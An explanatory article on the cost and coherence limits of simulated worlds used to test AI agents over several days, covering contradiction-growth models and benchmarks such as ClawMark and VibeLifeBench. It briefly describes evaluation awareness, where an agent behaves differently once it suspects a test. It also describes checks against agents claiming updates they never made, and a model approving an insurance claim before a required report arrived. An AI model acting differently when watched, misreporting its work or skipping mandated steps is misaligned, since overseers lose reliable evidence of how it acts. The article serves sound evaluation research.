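# Cost and coherence limits of simulated worlds for multi-day AI agent evaluations

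## What a multi-day simulated evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages, filling in forms, and placing orders. Before a company gives an agent access to its mailboxes and accounts, someone has to find out how it behaves there, and testing it with real customers and real money is expensive. Evaluators therefore build a simulated world with invented mail, a copy of a shop's website, and colleagues whose replies come from another language model. The agent works in this world, and the evaluators examine what it did.

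*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes static tests, in which the agent responds to fixed inputs, from interactive ones. It also places test settings on a range from controlled simulations to open settings such as the live web. Simulated office tests are interactive and controlled, and until recently they tended to last a single session. *ClawMark* (ClawMark Team, 2026) presents an office benchmark whose tasks run over several simulated workdays and compares it with six other benchmarks, none of which had tasks longer than a single day.

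### Why evaluators want episodes of days

Some agents already work for days at a time. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents that each do part of the work) around the clock for eight days. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), citing Wired, reports that in August OpenAI was testing a mode for its coding agent Codex in which the agent keeps working and sets itself follow-up tasks until someone puts it "to sleep".

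Agents ordinarily worked for much shorter periods at the start of 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was about 45 seconds. At the January peak, only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, though that threshold had nearly doubled in three months. The case for testing over days therefore rests on a small but growing share of agent use, though probably the share that people watch least closely.

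The other reason for long tests is that some failures take time to appear because they depend on earlier events. For example, an agent may order the same goods twice because it has lost track of Monday's order, or work from a price list that somebody replaced overnight. Mistakes that occur at random don't require one long run. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 turns on average, a test of 50 turns has about a 5% chance of catching one, and a test of 2,000 turns about an 86% chance. Forty separate tests of 50 turns do just as well as the long test, and they are much easier to build.

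*ClawMark* offers some evidence that such failures are common. It changes files, mail and spreadsheets between simulated days, sometimes without telling the agent. On the 73 tasks that last exactly three days, six of the seven models tested scored lower on the second day than on the first, a drop that a one-day test would have missed. Each day has its own checks, so harder items on day two may explain part of the drop.

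### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. The figure measures task difficulty in hours of human work. Readers easily mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone, a reading METR rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, t. (For some tasks it relies on estimates.) It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the results. One way to write the curve is

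p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p(h) = 1/2. If h is five hours, METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours. The model may need far less time than that, since agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

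Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Mediasat notes that an earlier research version of Claude needed 11 days. The running time fell almost ninefold, but the time human experts would need for the same job, which is what METR's scale tracks, did not change.

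Repeating a short task does not make it a long one in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. It looks for work that can't be split so easily, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new fault. An agent can therefore spend a week on short tasks or finish a long one in a few hours.

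The scale is poorly measured at the task lengths where multi-day testing begins. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer,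 as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A different limitation matters more for simulated offices. In a January note on the measure's limits, one of the researchers behind it wrote that the tasks were self-contained and that none involved back-and-forth with a human (METR, 2026). Most projects that take people months require such exchanges. Even a very long time horizon on these tasks would not show how a model copes with a week of colleagues who change their minds.

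### The purchasing assistant: state, observation, transition

In test design, "horizon" just means the length of a run. An invented example illustrates this and the other terms. A purchasing assistant works for a small manufacturer from Monday to Friday. It has to buy copper cable for next month's production, within a budget and in time for a delivery date. It has a file system, an email account and a calendar. It deals with four colleagues (the production manager, a warehouse clerk, an accountant and the head of purchasing) and buys from one supplier through the supplier's website. One commodity price, copper, changes during the week. The assistant takes 400 turns a day, or 2,000 in all.

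A turn is one action by the agent together with the world's response. For example, the agent opens a file and the contents appear, or it submits an order and a confirmation page loads. An episode is one complete run, here from Monday morning to the end of Friday. The horizon is the length of the episode, in this case 2,000 turns or five simulated days. It needs a unit because the number of turns in a simulated period can vary. In *YC-Bench* (2026), the agent runs a simulated startup for a year, but one command moves the clock straight to the next event, so the number of turns depends on how much happens that year. *CORPGEN* (2026) describes a system designed for several simulated workdays, but all its reported experiments ran in single-day sessions, lengthened by stringing together tasks from an existing benchmark.

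The meaning of "turn" also varies between sources. In *ClawMark* it means a whole working day, and in Anthropic's usage data it means everything Claude does between starting and stopping. Either can contain hundreds of turns in the narrow sense.

Simulated time is the time that passes inside the world, and wall-clock time is the time the computers take to run the simulation. If the purchasing assistant takes 400 turns in an eight-hour simulated workday, its turns fall 72 seconds apart on the office clock. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast had the model play the puzzle game from start to finish, pausing the game whenever the model was computing its next move. The run took 3,336 tool calls and about 24 hours, while the edited video without the pauses lasts about two hours. At that pace, the purchasing assistant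 would finish its week in about 14 hours, if the simulated office responded fast enough.

The state is everything that is true in the world at a moment, whether or not the agent has seen it. It includes the metres of cable in the warehouse, the current copper price, and the accountant's intention, so far unspoken, to cut the budget on Thursday. An observation is the part of the state that a turn shows to the agent. A transition is the change from one state to the next, after an action by the agent or an event from outside. In symbols, with k counting the turns:

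s(k+1) = T(s(k), a(k), e(k))

o(k+1) = O(s(k+1))

Here, s is the state, a is the agent's action, e is any outside event (a new price, an email from the warehouse), and o is the observation. T is the transition rule, and O determines what the agent sees. A simulator written as code computes both the state and the observation. Some simulators skip the state and produce each observation directly from the text of earlier ones, so nothing guarantees that Thursday's answer uses the same stock figure as Monday's.

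### Coherence, fidelity and realism

A simulated world is coherent if, for any two observations of it, a single history could have produced both. If the supplier's website confirms an order for 800 metres of cable on Tuesday, but on Thursday its order history shows that the manufacturer has never ordered anything, one of the two pages must be wrong and the world is incoherent. A coherent world can still change, and people in it can make mistakes. Copper can cost more on Thursday than on Tuesday, and the warehouse clerk can misremember a delivery, as long as the clerk's mistake is part of the world's state.

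Fidelity is how closely the simulator matches the real system it stands for. If the real supplier refuses orders below 500 metres and the simulated website accepts an order for three metres, the simulation is unfaithful on that point, even if its records are consistent with each other.

Realism is how hard it is for the agent to tell the simulation from real use, so it depends on the agent as well as the simulated world. Four simulated colleagues who all reply within a second at any hour, in the same polished prose, may reveal the test even if every fact in their messages is right. Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, which may change how the agent behaves.

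A world can have any of these properties without the others. If the copper price rises by exactly 1% every day and every invoice, budget sheet and email uses that price correctly, the result is perfectly coherent but unlike any real commodity market. A simulator can also be faithful at each step and contradict itself over the week, which is harder to catch. Each page of the simulated supplier's website could have the right layout and believable stock levels and delivery terms, so an evaluator who grades the pages one at a time would pass them all. The evaluator would find the missing order only by comparing Thursday's page with Tuesday's, and the number of such comparisons grows much faster than the number of pages.

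### Three ways of supplying a world

Much of a simulated office can be ordinary software. In a scripted environment, the designers code the rules and outside events in advance. *ClawMark*, for example, runs a working mail server, calendar and spreadsheet inside a closed container, with overnight changes chosen beforehand. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) describes a related method that fills rule-based templates with random values to create a stream of timed tasks for a simulated corporate intern.

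People are harder to script, because the agent may ask them anything. Evaluators often have a language model play each person from a description of their role, knowledge and aims. They call this a simulated user, whether the person is a customer, a colleague or a supplier.

A world model simulates the environment itself. From the history of the episode and the agent's latest action, it predicts what the environment would show next, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command. Designers don't have to rebuild the software, but unless they keep a separate record, the only state is what the model can recover from the history.

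Many test worlds combine these methods. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare office work, compares earlier designs. In WebArena and OSWorld, agents operate websites and desktop programs, no simulated people respond, and code checks the final state. Another design pairs the agent with a simulated customer and a written company policy for a shop or an airline. In a third, the agent plays a new employee while simulated characters hold the other jobs. Even *ClawMark*, whose running world is all code, contains some photographs that an image model generated and people inspected before any agent saw them.

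The purchasing assistant's office would probably also mix code and models. Code can run the files, email and calendar, and can read the copper price from a prepared list. Language models play the four colleagues. The supplier's website could be either a small working shop written in code or pages that a world model predicts on request. Each part then has to be consistent with the others as well as with itself. For example, the accountant may well refer to an invoice that isn't in the file system.

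## Why contradictions accumulate as an episode lengthens

If an accountant mentions an invoice that nobody can find, that is one contradiction. An evaluator planning a week-long test wants to know how many contradictions to expect, and whether a second week would double the number or more than double it. The answer depends on how contradictions arise, and three simple models of the process give very different forecasts. In these models, an episode is clean if no two of its observations contradict each other, and T is the number of turns in the episode.

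### Constant risk per turn

The simplest assumption is that every turn has the same small chance e of introducing a contradiction, whatever happened before. One turn goes well with probability 1 − e, two turns with probability (1 − e)², and a whole episode with probability

P(clean) = (1 − e)^T

If each turn has a 0.1% chance of introducing a contradiction (e = 0.1%), 95% of 50-turn tests will be free of contradictions, compared with only 13.5% of the purchasing assistant's 2,000-turn weeks and 1.8% of 4,000-turn fortnights. The expected number of contradictions over T turns is eT, which gives two in the week and four in the fortnight. To give the week a 95% chance of having none, the designers would have to reduce e to about one turn in 39,000.

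*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) applies the same formula to language models, counting word fragments instead of turns, and concludes that long outputs become incoherent exponentially fast. That conclusion also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. The formula fits clean episodes better, because one visible contradiction spoils an episode even if everything afterwards is right. It still assumes that turns are independent and that a contradiction is no more likely at turn 1,900 than at turn 19.

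### Clashes between pairs of statements

Turn 1,900 may well be riskier, because it has more to agree with. Suppose each turn shows the agent one statement. The second statement can clash with the first, the third with either of two, and the last with T − 1 others. Adding these up gives T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair clashes with the same small probability q, independently of the rest, then

P(clean) = (1 − q)^(T(T−1)/2) ≈ exp(−qT²/2)

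A week of 2,000 turns contains 1,999,000 pairs. If q is one in a million, the expected number of contradictions is two and the chance of a week without one is 13.5%, as before. A fortnight contains nearly eight million pairs, so the expected number rises to eight and the chance of no contradictions falls to 0.03%. When the risk applies to each pair, doubling the episode's length raises the chance of no contradictions to the fourth power, whereas under constant risk it would only square it.

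Short pilots in such a world understate the risk of contradictions in longer episodes. A 50-turn trial has only 1,225 pairs of statements and a 99.9% chance of containing no contradictions. Five separate one-day tests of 400 turns each have a 67% chance of all being free of contradictions, but the same five days run as one episode have only a 13.5% chance, because most of the pairs in the longer episode are between statements from different days.

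*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) makes a similar argument about novels, in which characters and events accumulate roughly in proportion to length and each new passage has to be consistent with all of them. The weak point is the assumption that q is constant. Most pairs of statements in an office are unrelated, and a delivery date cannot contradict the accountant's phone number. If a new statement bears on about 20 earlier ones however long the episode runs, the risk per turn is again constant, at 20q. The quadratic form is more plausible for running totals, because the budget remaining on Friday has to agree with every purchase since Monday.

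### A simulator that takes its own output as input

Both formulas treat contradictions as independent events. But a world model that keeps no record of the state has to infer it from the text of the episode, much of which the model itself wrote. If it generates a page with false information on Tuesday, that page becomes part of the evidence it uses to generate Wednesday's page.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an exact formula for a small case due to Kääriäinen. One way to picture it is a predictor that passes a yes-or-no fact from turn to turn, such as whether the supplier has an open order. Given the correct previous value, it gets the next one wrong with probability ε. When it runs alone, it copies its own previous value, so a wrong answer stays wrong until another slip happens to flip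 it back. The expected number of wrong answers is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

With ε = 0.1%, that comes to 1.2 wrong answers in 50 turns, about 755 in 2,000 and about 1,750 in 4,000. Independent slips at the same rate would give only two wrong answers in 2,000 turns. The count at first grows roughly as εT²/2, then approaches half of all turns as each answer becomes equally likely to be right or wrong.

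In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to play a racing game and Mario Bros. by copying an expert. A program trained this way might err in only one in a thousand of the situations the expert meets. But one error can take the car to the edge of the track, where the expert never drove and the training examples are no help, so more errors can follow. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can therefore reach εT², where ε is the error rate in the expert's situations. A simulator trained and graded on real histories has the same problem, because its measured error rate applies only to those histories and not to ones that contain its own errors.

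Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a matching result for imperfect models of an environment. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), specifies how accurate a model's transition probabilities must be for an agent's score in the model to stay close to its score in the real environment. The permitted error shrinks at least with the square of the episode's length, so an episode twice as long needs a model at least four times as accurate.

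Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out a version for episodes of fixed length. Let d be the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states in any one turn, and let each turn score between 0 and 1. If the model scores each state correctly, the two total scores differ by at most

d · T(T − 1)/2

The term arises because a departure from the true course, which has probability at most d at any given turn, can spoil the score of every later turn. There are T − 1 turns after the first, T − 2 after the second, and so on, for a total of T(T − 1)/2. This equals the number of statement pairs, but here each pair is a turn where an error can occur and a later turn it can damage.

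### What the quadratic term assumes

The total extra cost grows with the square of the horizon only under certain conditions. The first is that errors do lasting damage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove that if a single mistake never adds more than u to the cost of later turns, the total extra cost is at most uTε, which is linear in the horizon T as long as u does not grow with T. Here ε must be the error rate in situations the learner itself brings about, which is harder to measure than the error rate on an expert's examples.

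The score also has to add up over turns. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers simulators of machine-learning work in which only the final state earns a score between 0 and 1. The simulator then adds at most Tε to the error, and never more than 1. This linear bound applies if the evaluators grade the purchasing assistant only on whether the cable arrives. If they grade each working day, an error on Monday can affect all five daily scores.

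The quadratic describes only the early part of the curve. Lobel and Parr show that after t turns the model's distribution over states still overlaps with the true one by at least (1 − d)^t, which is the constant-risk formula. They use this to tighten the bound to T − (1 − (1 − d)^T)/d, and construct a case that reaches it. With d = 0.1% and a 4,000-turn episode, the older bound allows an error of 7,998 points, although the maximum possible is 4,000. The newer bound allows about 3,018, which is still three quarters of the total.

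Simulating in shorter stretches avoids much of this problem. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, started their model from states that had occurred in the real environment and ran it for only k steps at a time. In their bound, the term for the model's own error then grows in proportion to k. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, training went best when k rose from 1 to 15. Runs of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but gave worse results, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate for effective learning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error as a problem and describes a similar remedy of returning to observed evidence at intervals. The remedy suits training better than multi-day testing, because an evaluator who restarts the world every 15 turns can't see how Monday's events affect Friday's.

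These bounds all concern fidelity, which a world can lose while staying coherent. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a simulator that made a wrong transition and then stayed consistent with it. The agent completed 97% of household tasks inside the simulation, but its actions succeeded only 3% of the time when the researchers replayed them in the real environment. In the purchasing assistant's world, a lost order might cause one visible contradiction on Wednesday and none afterwards, because no later page would show the order.

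### Why an error persists, and why repair is hard

The agent's actions also make errors persist. Suppose that on Tuesday the simulated warehouse clerk writes that 1,200 metres of cable are in stock, while the stock record shows 200. By Wednesday evening, the agent has copied 1,200 into its notes, reduced a planned supplier order, and emailed the production manager, who has brought a large job forward. The clerk's message may no longer be in the text the simulator can use, but its consequences remain, and the simulator has to determine what happens when a job that needs 900 metres begins.

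Until the agent sees the second of two clashing statements, the designers can still prevent the contradiction by checking each observation against the record before they release it. Once the agent has seen both, every repair has a price:

- Going back to 200 metres leaves the clerk's email in the agent's inbox and the larger figure in its notes.
- Making 1,200 metres true means changing delivery notes and invoices that the agent may have read, and it gives the agent an easier task than the designers intended.
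- The clerk can apologise for a miscount. This is often the best choice, since real clerks miscount and the history is then consistent. It works badly for a supplier's database that has lost a confirmed order, and a clerk who apologises every morning is hardly realistic.
- The evaluators can restore a saved copy of the world from before the error. They have to restore the agent's notes and conversation history too, and pay again for all the discarded turns.

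Contradictions are easier to fix in fiction, because a writer can revise earlier chapters before anyone reads them. Wan and Chen's story-writing system has a tool that replaces a passage in an earlier chapter when the model finds a factual error there. An evaluator can make such edits only to parts of the simulated world that the agent has not seen.

### How the three laws fare against evidence

Counts of contradictions in language models' stories of different lengths offer a useful test. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave many models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had another model list the contradictions. The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story, as it would if the risk of error stayed constant throughout. The correlation between length and errors was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97) than for Claude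 Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). Many stories fell well short of the requested length, so the longer and shorter ones may also have differed in other ways.

Wan and Chen set the length of each story in advance, from 10,000 to 100,000 words. They checked roughly the last 10,000 words against the whole story and counted only contradictions in which the later statement fell in those words. If the risk of contradiction were constant throughout a story, this count should not depend on the story's length. If every pair of statements were equally likely to clash, the count should be 19 times as high in the longest stories as in the shortest, because the last 10,000 words of a 100,000-word story can also contradict the 90,000 words before them.

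The measured rise was far smaller. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words in that final stretch, for two models and two kinds of memory. With the first kind of memory, the model rewrote a summary after each chapter. With the second, it updated a structured list of characters, past events and unresolved plot points, and could look up earlier chapters.

| Model and memory | 10,000-word stories | 100,000-word stories | Change |
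|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 11.8 | +29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured list | 6.4 | 7.2 | +13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.4 | +41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured list | 6.8 | 7.2 | +6% |

These figures count strongly against a constant q. *ConWriter* (2026) provides further evidence against it from shorter texts. Some models had fewer contradictions per word at 12,000 words than at 3,000, although the comparison used a small subset of tasks. Constant risk with a modest upward correction therefore looks like the better first guess for a simulated office. That guess is uncertain because the stories followed fixed outlines and nobody in them was asking questions, whereas a purchasing agent returns to the same stock figures every day and chooses for itself what to compare.

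The assumption that contradictions occur independently is less accurate. Li and colleagues found that stories with more factual errors also tended to have more errors of characterisation and setting. In the two models they examined for this, next-word predictions were also less certain in contradictory passages. Such clustering makes episodes without contradictions more common than the formulas suggest. If a 2,000-turn week averages two contradictions but they always come in groups of four, it averages half a group, and the chance of a week with none is about 61% instead of 13.5%. The weeks that do have contradictions then have more of them on average.

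The distance between a fact and its contradiction also matters. For geographical errors, it averaged 31% of the story's length, which would be about a day and a half in a five-day episode. A one-afternoon test would miss most of these errors.

Many contradictions go unnoticed. Suppose two files in an office written in advance contradict each other. If an agent opens each file independently with 30% probability, it will open both only 9% of the time. Even a reader who sees both may miss the contradiction. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, two professional novelists who were looking for them found 17%, and an automatic checker found 55%. An unnoticed contradiction can still lead the agent to a wrong decision.

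Real office documents also contain mistakes, so a checker that flags every disagreement between documents will overcount the simulator's errors. The agent may reasonably attribute one of these errors to a careless colleague.

Of the causes of accumulating contradictions, designers can do most about feedback, in which one error leads to others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that trained world models drifted little in text games with fixed rules but more in a simulated web shop, where starting from real search results removed nearly all of the drift for one agent. Keeping the state outside the simulator is a stronger measure. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a simulator that has to reconstruct the state from the history with one that receives the current state, the agent's action and the code for that action at every turn. The recorded state in the benchmark is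 always correct, so an error on one item cannot affect the next.

A running world has that protection only if something reliable updates the record. If ordinary code subtracts the delivered cable from the stock, the feedback law no longer applies to the stock figure. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model writing the update can give the agent a correct-looking reply while storing the wrong number. Every later page will then agree with the wrong number, so the world will be coherent even though the stock figure is false.

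### Measurements that would tell the laws apart

A success rate at one episode length cannot show which law a simulator follows. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that most benchmarks report only this, not how performance falls as episodes lengthen. The share of clean episodes is also an inefficient measure, because in 100 two-week runs an evaluator would expect about two clean ones under constant risk and none under clashing pairs, but could easily see one or none in either case.

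Counting contradictions by the turn at which the second of the two conflicting statements appears is far cheaper and does not require longer episodes. With 20 runs of the 2,000-turn week and an average of two contradictions per run, there would be 40 contradictions to count. If the risk per turn is constant, about 20 should fall in each half of the week. If contradictions come from clashing pairs of statements, about 10 should fall in the first half and 30 in the second. Many contradictions in a few runs and none in many others would indicate clustering.

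The checker has to detect contradictions equally well at every episode length. When Wan and Chen had a model judge whole stories, the apparent density of errors fell by roughly 40% from 20,000 to 50,000 words and again from 50,000 to 100,000, because the judge could not list every error in such a long text. They therefore counted errors within a final stretch of fixed size. An evaluator can do the same, and can also plant contradictions between statements a known distance apart, such as ten turns or three days, to measure what share the checker finds.

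Detecting feedback requires an experiment, because its early growth is quadratic, like that of clashing pairs. The evaluator can save the world at turn 1,000 and continue it twice, once from the simulator's own history and once from a corrected state. If the corrected copy makes clearly fewer errors over the next 100 turns, the simulator's earlier mistakes are causing new ones. The evaluator can also plant a single false fact and count the turns until the simulator returns to the truth. This would show how long the damage lasts, which determines whether growth is linear or quadratic. The measured rates of drift for simulated colleagues and predicted web pages may well differ, so each part of the office needs its own count.

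## Office worlds written as code and scripted events

Ordinary software can keep the files, mail and calendar of a simulated office consistent over time. If the purchasing assistant deletes a quotation on Monday, a search on Thursday won't find it. Every later observation comes from the same disk, so no language model has to keep track of the deletion.

*ClawMark* runs a mail server, a calendar, a spreadsheet, a file folder and a store of shared notes. All five start afresh for each task, keep their records through its simulated days, and disappear when it ends. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a lighter design, with twelve phone apps written as small Python programs that hold their data in memory. Such a world always responds the same way if the starting data, random seed and actions are the same.

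The software behind these office worlds keeps each service's own records consistent, but keeping them consistent across services takes separate work. The software also doesn't generate outside events, so somebody has to write them, such as a rise in the copper price on Wednesday or a budget cut by the accountant on Thursday. A scripted episode therefore consists of starting records, a dated list of events, and code that checks the result.

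### A fire claim over six working days

In one *ClawMark* task, the agent assesses a company's insurance claim for ¥1.2 million of fire damage. The episode lasts six simulated working days. Before the first day, code loads the starting records into the five services. Each day opens with a message that wakes the agent and contains the day's request and any news. The agent reads documents, queries the services and writes its results into them, for at most two hours of wall-clock time. When it stops, code runs that day's checks. The script then makes its changes for the next morning.

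Some of those changes are unannounced, so the agent finds out about them only if it looks. On Wednesday 15 May, a warehouse sensor log appears, an access log gains a new entry, and a new version of the rate table replaces the old one. If the agent works from an earlier copy of the rates, its figures may be wrong even though its arithmetic is right.

The second day includes a "red line", a heavily weighted check that fails if the agent approves or rejects the claim before the fire department's final report arrives. The last three days follow the same pattern of message, changes and checks. The whole task has 22 checks, and the score is

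score = (total weight of the checks passed) / (total weight of all checks)

The benchmark also counts full successes, tasks where the agent passed every check. The checks use the contents of the services rather than the agent's account of its work, so an agent gets no credit for reporting a spreadsheet update it never made.

A shorter task, about a car insurance claim, shows the effect of a red line. The claimant presses for quick approval on the third day, but the technical report that should settle the claim arrives only on the fourth. The model Kimi K2.5 passed seven other checks on the third day but crossed the red line by approving the claim, which cut its score for the task from 58.1% to 48.8%. *ClawMark* always starts the next day, whatever the agent did, so the agent still received the report after approving the claim. This happens in real insurance offices too, but a fixed script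 does not always fit the agent's choices so well.

### What the scores measure

The benchmark has 100 tasks in 13 professional fields, with 1,537 checks in total. Tasks last two to six simulated days, 3.6 on average. Among the seven models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best weighted score, 75.8 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best rate of full success, 20.0%. Both models are now several releases old. The gap between the two measures is not very surprising, because an agent with an independent 75% chance of passing each of 15 checks would pass all 15 only about 1.3% of the time. The observed rates of 14% and 20% are higher than that, which means that failures are concentrated in some tasks while others have none.

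The strongest models scored much lower on the second day of the three-day tasks. Opus 4.6 fell from 80.6 to 69.0 and Sonnet 4.6 from 83.1 to 72.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than two points and Qwen 3.6 Plus gained one. Four models regained one to four points on the third day, but six of the seven still finished below their first-day score.

The first outside changes arrive on the second day. Models failed 56.5% of the checks labelled as tests of silent changes, compared with 31.6% of all checks. But these checks make up only about 3% of the total, so they can directly explain perhaps one point of an eleven-point drop. The rest would have to come from the knock-on effects of missed changes or from harder work on the second day, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

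The scores also depend on the harness, the program that passes a model's commands to the services and returns the results. *ClawMark* used one harness for all seven models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports later runs of three models with four harnesses on the same tasks. One model, K2, averaged about 12% with two of the harnesses and did much better with the other two. The world was the same each time, so a low score in a scripted office may reflect the harness as much as the model.

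### Stretching the script to several weeks

*VibeLifeBench* (2026) applies the same method to private life, with tasks such as a rental dispute, a renovation or a family trip. Its 200 tasks have a median length of 29 simulated days, and the longest lasts about 111. The tasks share 22 imitation services, including a bank, a travel agency and a weather service. The scripts contain 7,453 events, of which 1,483 change the world silently, and 12,261 checks grade the results.

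The tasks can span many weeks because they skip the empty ones. Each task is divided into stages, with a median of 24, and a stage is a point at which the agent has to act or the code has to check something. A quiet fortnight can be one stage, while a busy departure day can be several. Episodes therefore cover many simulated days in fairly few turns. Claude Opus 5 made 316 tool calls in an average run, or about 11 per simulated day. The purchasing assistant, at 400 turns a day, would exceed that total in one day. Since contradictions arise between observations, a month of this kind has fewer opportunities for them than a single busy day in the office.

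Opus 5 had the best average score, 32.5 out of 100. On the checks attached to single stages, it passed 52.0% in the first third of the timeline and 37.7% in the last, and the other six models also dropped by 10 to 15 percentage points. This fits the idea that agents lose track of their commitments, but late checks often build on earlier work, so an agent can lose points several times for one early omission. The number of simulated days had almost no relation to a task's score (a correlation of 0.02), so a longer timeline does not by itself make a test harder.

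### Generating new versions of a world

Writing all this by hand is slow, and a fixed world goes stale once developers have tuned their agents to it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built a system called ProEvolve that produces changed versions of an environment by program. It starts from a graph of, say, an online shop. The nodes are fields of data, such as a customer number or an order number, and the links are relations between them or tools that lead from one to another. A language model proposes one of three edits:

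- It can add a capability, such as payment by instalments, with the records and tools this needs.
- It can add a shortcut, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to everything that customer has bought.
- It can remove a tool or a link.

ProEvolve then rewrites the shop's code to match the edited graph and tests the result. The graph lists what depends on what, so a change to the orders table also reaches the tools that read it. The system made 200 versions with 3,000 tasks from one shop, and 20 versions with 300 tasks from one airline booking service. About 96% of the shop versions and 87% of the airline versions had no bugs in their tools, and the system filters out faulty versions before building on them.

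The edits changed how agents behaved. GPT-5 completed 56% of task steps in the original shop, 77% after the shortcuts and 45% after the removals. The removals also raised its tool calls from 8.1 to 20.6 per task because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Each task runs inside a single version, so ProEvolve supplies more worlds but not longer episodes. It also doesn't specify what a simulated colleague should write the next day to an agent that did something unexpected.

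### When the agent leaves the script

Suppose the purchasing assistant's calendar shows a call with the supplier at nine on Wednesday, and the head of purchasing is scripted to email at eleven to ask what price the supplier offered. On Tuesday the agent decides the call is unnecessary and cancels it. The calendar and the mail server both work correctly, but the head of purchasing still asks about a call that never took place. The agent may conclude that the head of purchasing is forgetful, although nothing in the simulation's state makes that true.

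To prevent this, the author would have to write a different Wednesday for each thing the agent might do on Tuesday. If the agent has b options each day that affect later days, there are b^d possible histories after d days. With three options a day, the author needs one version of Monday, three of Tuesday, nine of Wednesday, 27 of Thursday and 81 of Friday, 121 in all. A 29-day task would have about 69 trillion histories.

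The author's actual workload is smaller, because many different histories can share the same version of an event. If an email on Friday mentions only the supplier call and the cable order, it needs at most four versions, one for each combination of the call being held or cancelled and the order being placed or not. In general, an event that depends on m yes-or-no facts needs at most 2^m versions, however many days have passed. The author still has to know which facts those are, and an agent with full access to the mail and the calendar can change facts that nobody thought of.

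The family trip to Japan in *VibeLifeBench* shows how easily a fixed timeline can include an assumption about what the agent has already done. The agent is responsible for the bookings. On the third day the airline changes the aircraft, and a competent agent is supposed to choose new seats. On the last day the return flight is more than four hours late, and the agent should obtain meal vouchers. Both events could happen whatever the agent did earlier, but the expected responses make sense only if the family has tickets.

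In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft measured how often an agent's own work disrupts scripted tasks. They simulated six months in a company and tested agents on 120 tasks, one employee and one day at a time. In each run, they excluded between zero and seven tasks because the agent had changed their starting records while doing another task. That is up to 6% of tasks, even though an employee's day contained only 1.3 tasks on average and nothing carried over to the next day. The count is a minimum, because they excluded an affected task only if the agent attempted it and failed. A week of connected work would give the agent many more chances to disrupt later tasks.

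### Keeping the script and the agent together

The bluntest solution is to end the run when the agent makes a mistake. Froger and colleagues faced this problem because their annotators planned later messages around an ideal sequence of actions. Where they can, they check the agent's work at the end of each exchange with the user and release the next event only if the work is right. This saves computing and guarantees that the next message fits what the agent has done. But if an agent has a 70% chance of getting through each day without an error, only 24% of its runs starting on Monday will reach Friday, and evaluators can't use this method to study what happens after a mistake.

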